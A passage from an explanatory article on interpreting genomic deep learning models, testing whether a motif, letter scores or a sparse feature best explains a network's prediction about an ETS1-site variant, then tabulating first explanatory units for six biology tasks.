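For the letter scores, reappearance is the share of the ten highest-scoring letters that are also in a copy's top ten. The share expected by chance is 10/200, or 5%. The motif reappears in nine copies, and shuffled versions of it pass the same search 10% of the time. The sparse feature reappears in four copies, and arbitrary features with similar activity reappear 5% of the time.

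All three candidates beat the baseline by the required margin, but only the motif meets the stability threshold. Its nine successes out of ten give a 95% lower bound of 0.61 on its true reappearance rate, or 0.56 after the chance correction, which is still above the threshold. The feature's four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.70, so the team can say only that it hasn't shown the feature to be stable.

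The candidates also disagree about which DNA matters. Four of the ten highest-scoring letters lie about 30 letters upstream of the ETS1 site, and the sparse feature is active in both places. The motif covers only the site. To find out whether the upstream letters matter, the team inserts different combinations into 100 neutral sequences, whose predicted activity is low enough to leave room for an increase. The table gives the average rise in the original network:

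| Inserted at the site | Without the upstream letters | With the upstream letters |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| ETS1 site with the variant | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Intact ETS1 site | 0.90 | 1.25 |

The variant lowers the effect of the site by 0.80 (67% of the original fall) without the upstream letters and by 1.10 (92%) with them. The upstream letters do almost nothing alone but strengthen an intact site. The letter scores and the feature therefore captured a real effect that the motif leaves out.

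The team repeats the insertion in the ten retrained copies. The variant's effect without the upstream letters is above 0.60, half of the original fall, in all ten copies, but the upstream letters strengthen the site by at least 0.10 in only five. In the original network, restoring the sparse feature to its normal strength recovers 0.70 of the fall, so the feature also passes the intervention test, though it still fails on stability.

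The motif is the only candidate that passes every test, so the team reports that the network classifies the variant as harmful mainly because it disrupts an ETS1 site. The team also reports that upstream letters strengthen this effect in the original network but not reliably in other copies. The letter scores are finer and predicted the original network's behaviour better, but their stability was 0.40, below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 after seeing this result would have changed the conclusion. Someone interested only in the original network could have omitted the stability requirement from the start, and the letter scores would have been a good choice.

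The laboratory then tests the explanation in cells. The variant lowers the promoter's activity by 40%, and a different change that disrupts the same site lowers it by 45%. Changing one letter of the site in a way that ETS1 tolerates has no measurable effect, and neither does changing the upstream letters. These results support the disrupted motif as the cause of the lower activity in cells, though the effect is smaller than the network predicted. They don't show whether the variant harms a patient, which depends on what the gene does and how much of its activity the body needs.

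### First candidates for six tasks

The motif is also a sensible first unit to try for other variants in regulatory DNA. *EVEE* offers an alternative that also covers variants elsewhere in the genome. It uses classifiers on Evo 2's activations to estimate which annotated functions a variant disrupts, and a language model turns the results into a written explanation. Goodfire reports, in work still under peer review, that a related classifier separates disease-causing variants from harmless ones with a score of 0.997, where 0.5 is chance. That score covers all types of variant together, so it may partly reflect differences between types, and it doesn't measure whether the written explanations are right.

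The evidence for motifs is stronger when the task is to predict transcription factor binding. In *DeepVRegulome*, 402 of 462 models learned at least one pattern that resembled a known motif. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) scored sparse features from HyenaDNA against binding sites in the JASPAR database. If those sites come from scanning DNA with known motifs, as JASPAR's genome-wide predictions do, a feature with a perfect score would only reproduce the scan. Sparse features would be the natural first choice only if they predicted measured binding better than motifs do.

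For responses to perturbation, the first candidate should be a simple statistic, such as each gene's average response to perturbations. *AI for Biologists* (2026) cites several benchmarks that favour simple methods over single-cell foundation models. One is subtitled "one PCA still rules them all", referring to principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data with a few directions.

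The case for using sparse features is strongest in auditing, because they can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. *Decode-gLM* found features in the DNA model Nucleotide Transformer that matched an enhancer (a stretch of DNA that increases gene activity) from cytomegalovirus, a human virus. The training data were supposed to exclude viral genomes, and tracing the signal revealed contamination in reference databases. The finding didn't depend on the same features reappearing if the model were retrained, because researchers could check the databases directly.

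In the table, "evidence" means that published comparisons support the first candidate, and "judgement" means that the choice rests mainly on the arguments above.

| Task | First candidate | Reason | Test most likely to overturn it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a regulatory variant | The motif it creates or disrupts | A laboratory can edit it, and retrained copies of Basenji2 agreed more about whole motifs than about single letters | Insert the motif into neutral DNA with and without the variant | Some evidence, from one model and known motifs |
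| Transcription factor binding | Motif | Networks often learn patterns that match known binding sites | Check whether counts of short strings predict binding equally well | Evidence |
| Cell state | A low-dimensional subspace | Development is often continuous, and a few coordinates may be more stable than separate features | Fit the same number of coordinates directly to gene expression | Judgement |
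| Response to perturbation | Single-gene statistics | Simple baselines match or beat most deep learning models | Find a model that beats the average response for genes it has not seen perturbed, then test its explanation | Evidence |
| Protein design | Sparse features, with single residues as the simple alternative | Steering with features produced good designs in most datasets | Make designs with the same search method for every unit, add random mutations, and measure them all in a laboratory | Some evidence, mostly from computer-scored designs |
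| Auditing a model for shortcuts | Sparse features | They can expose a problem without a prior suspicion | Remove the suspected signal from the input and see whether the predictions change | Some evidence, from individual cases |
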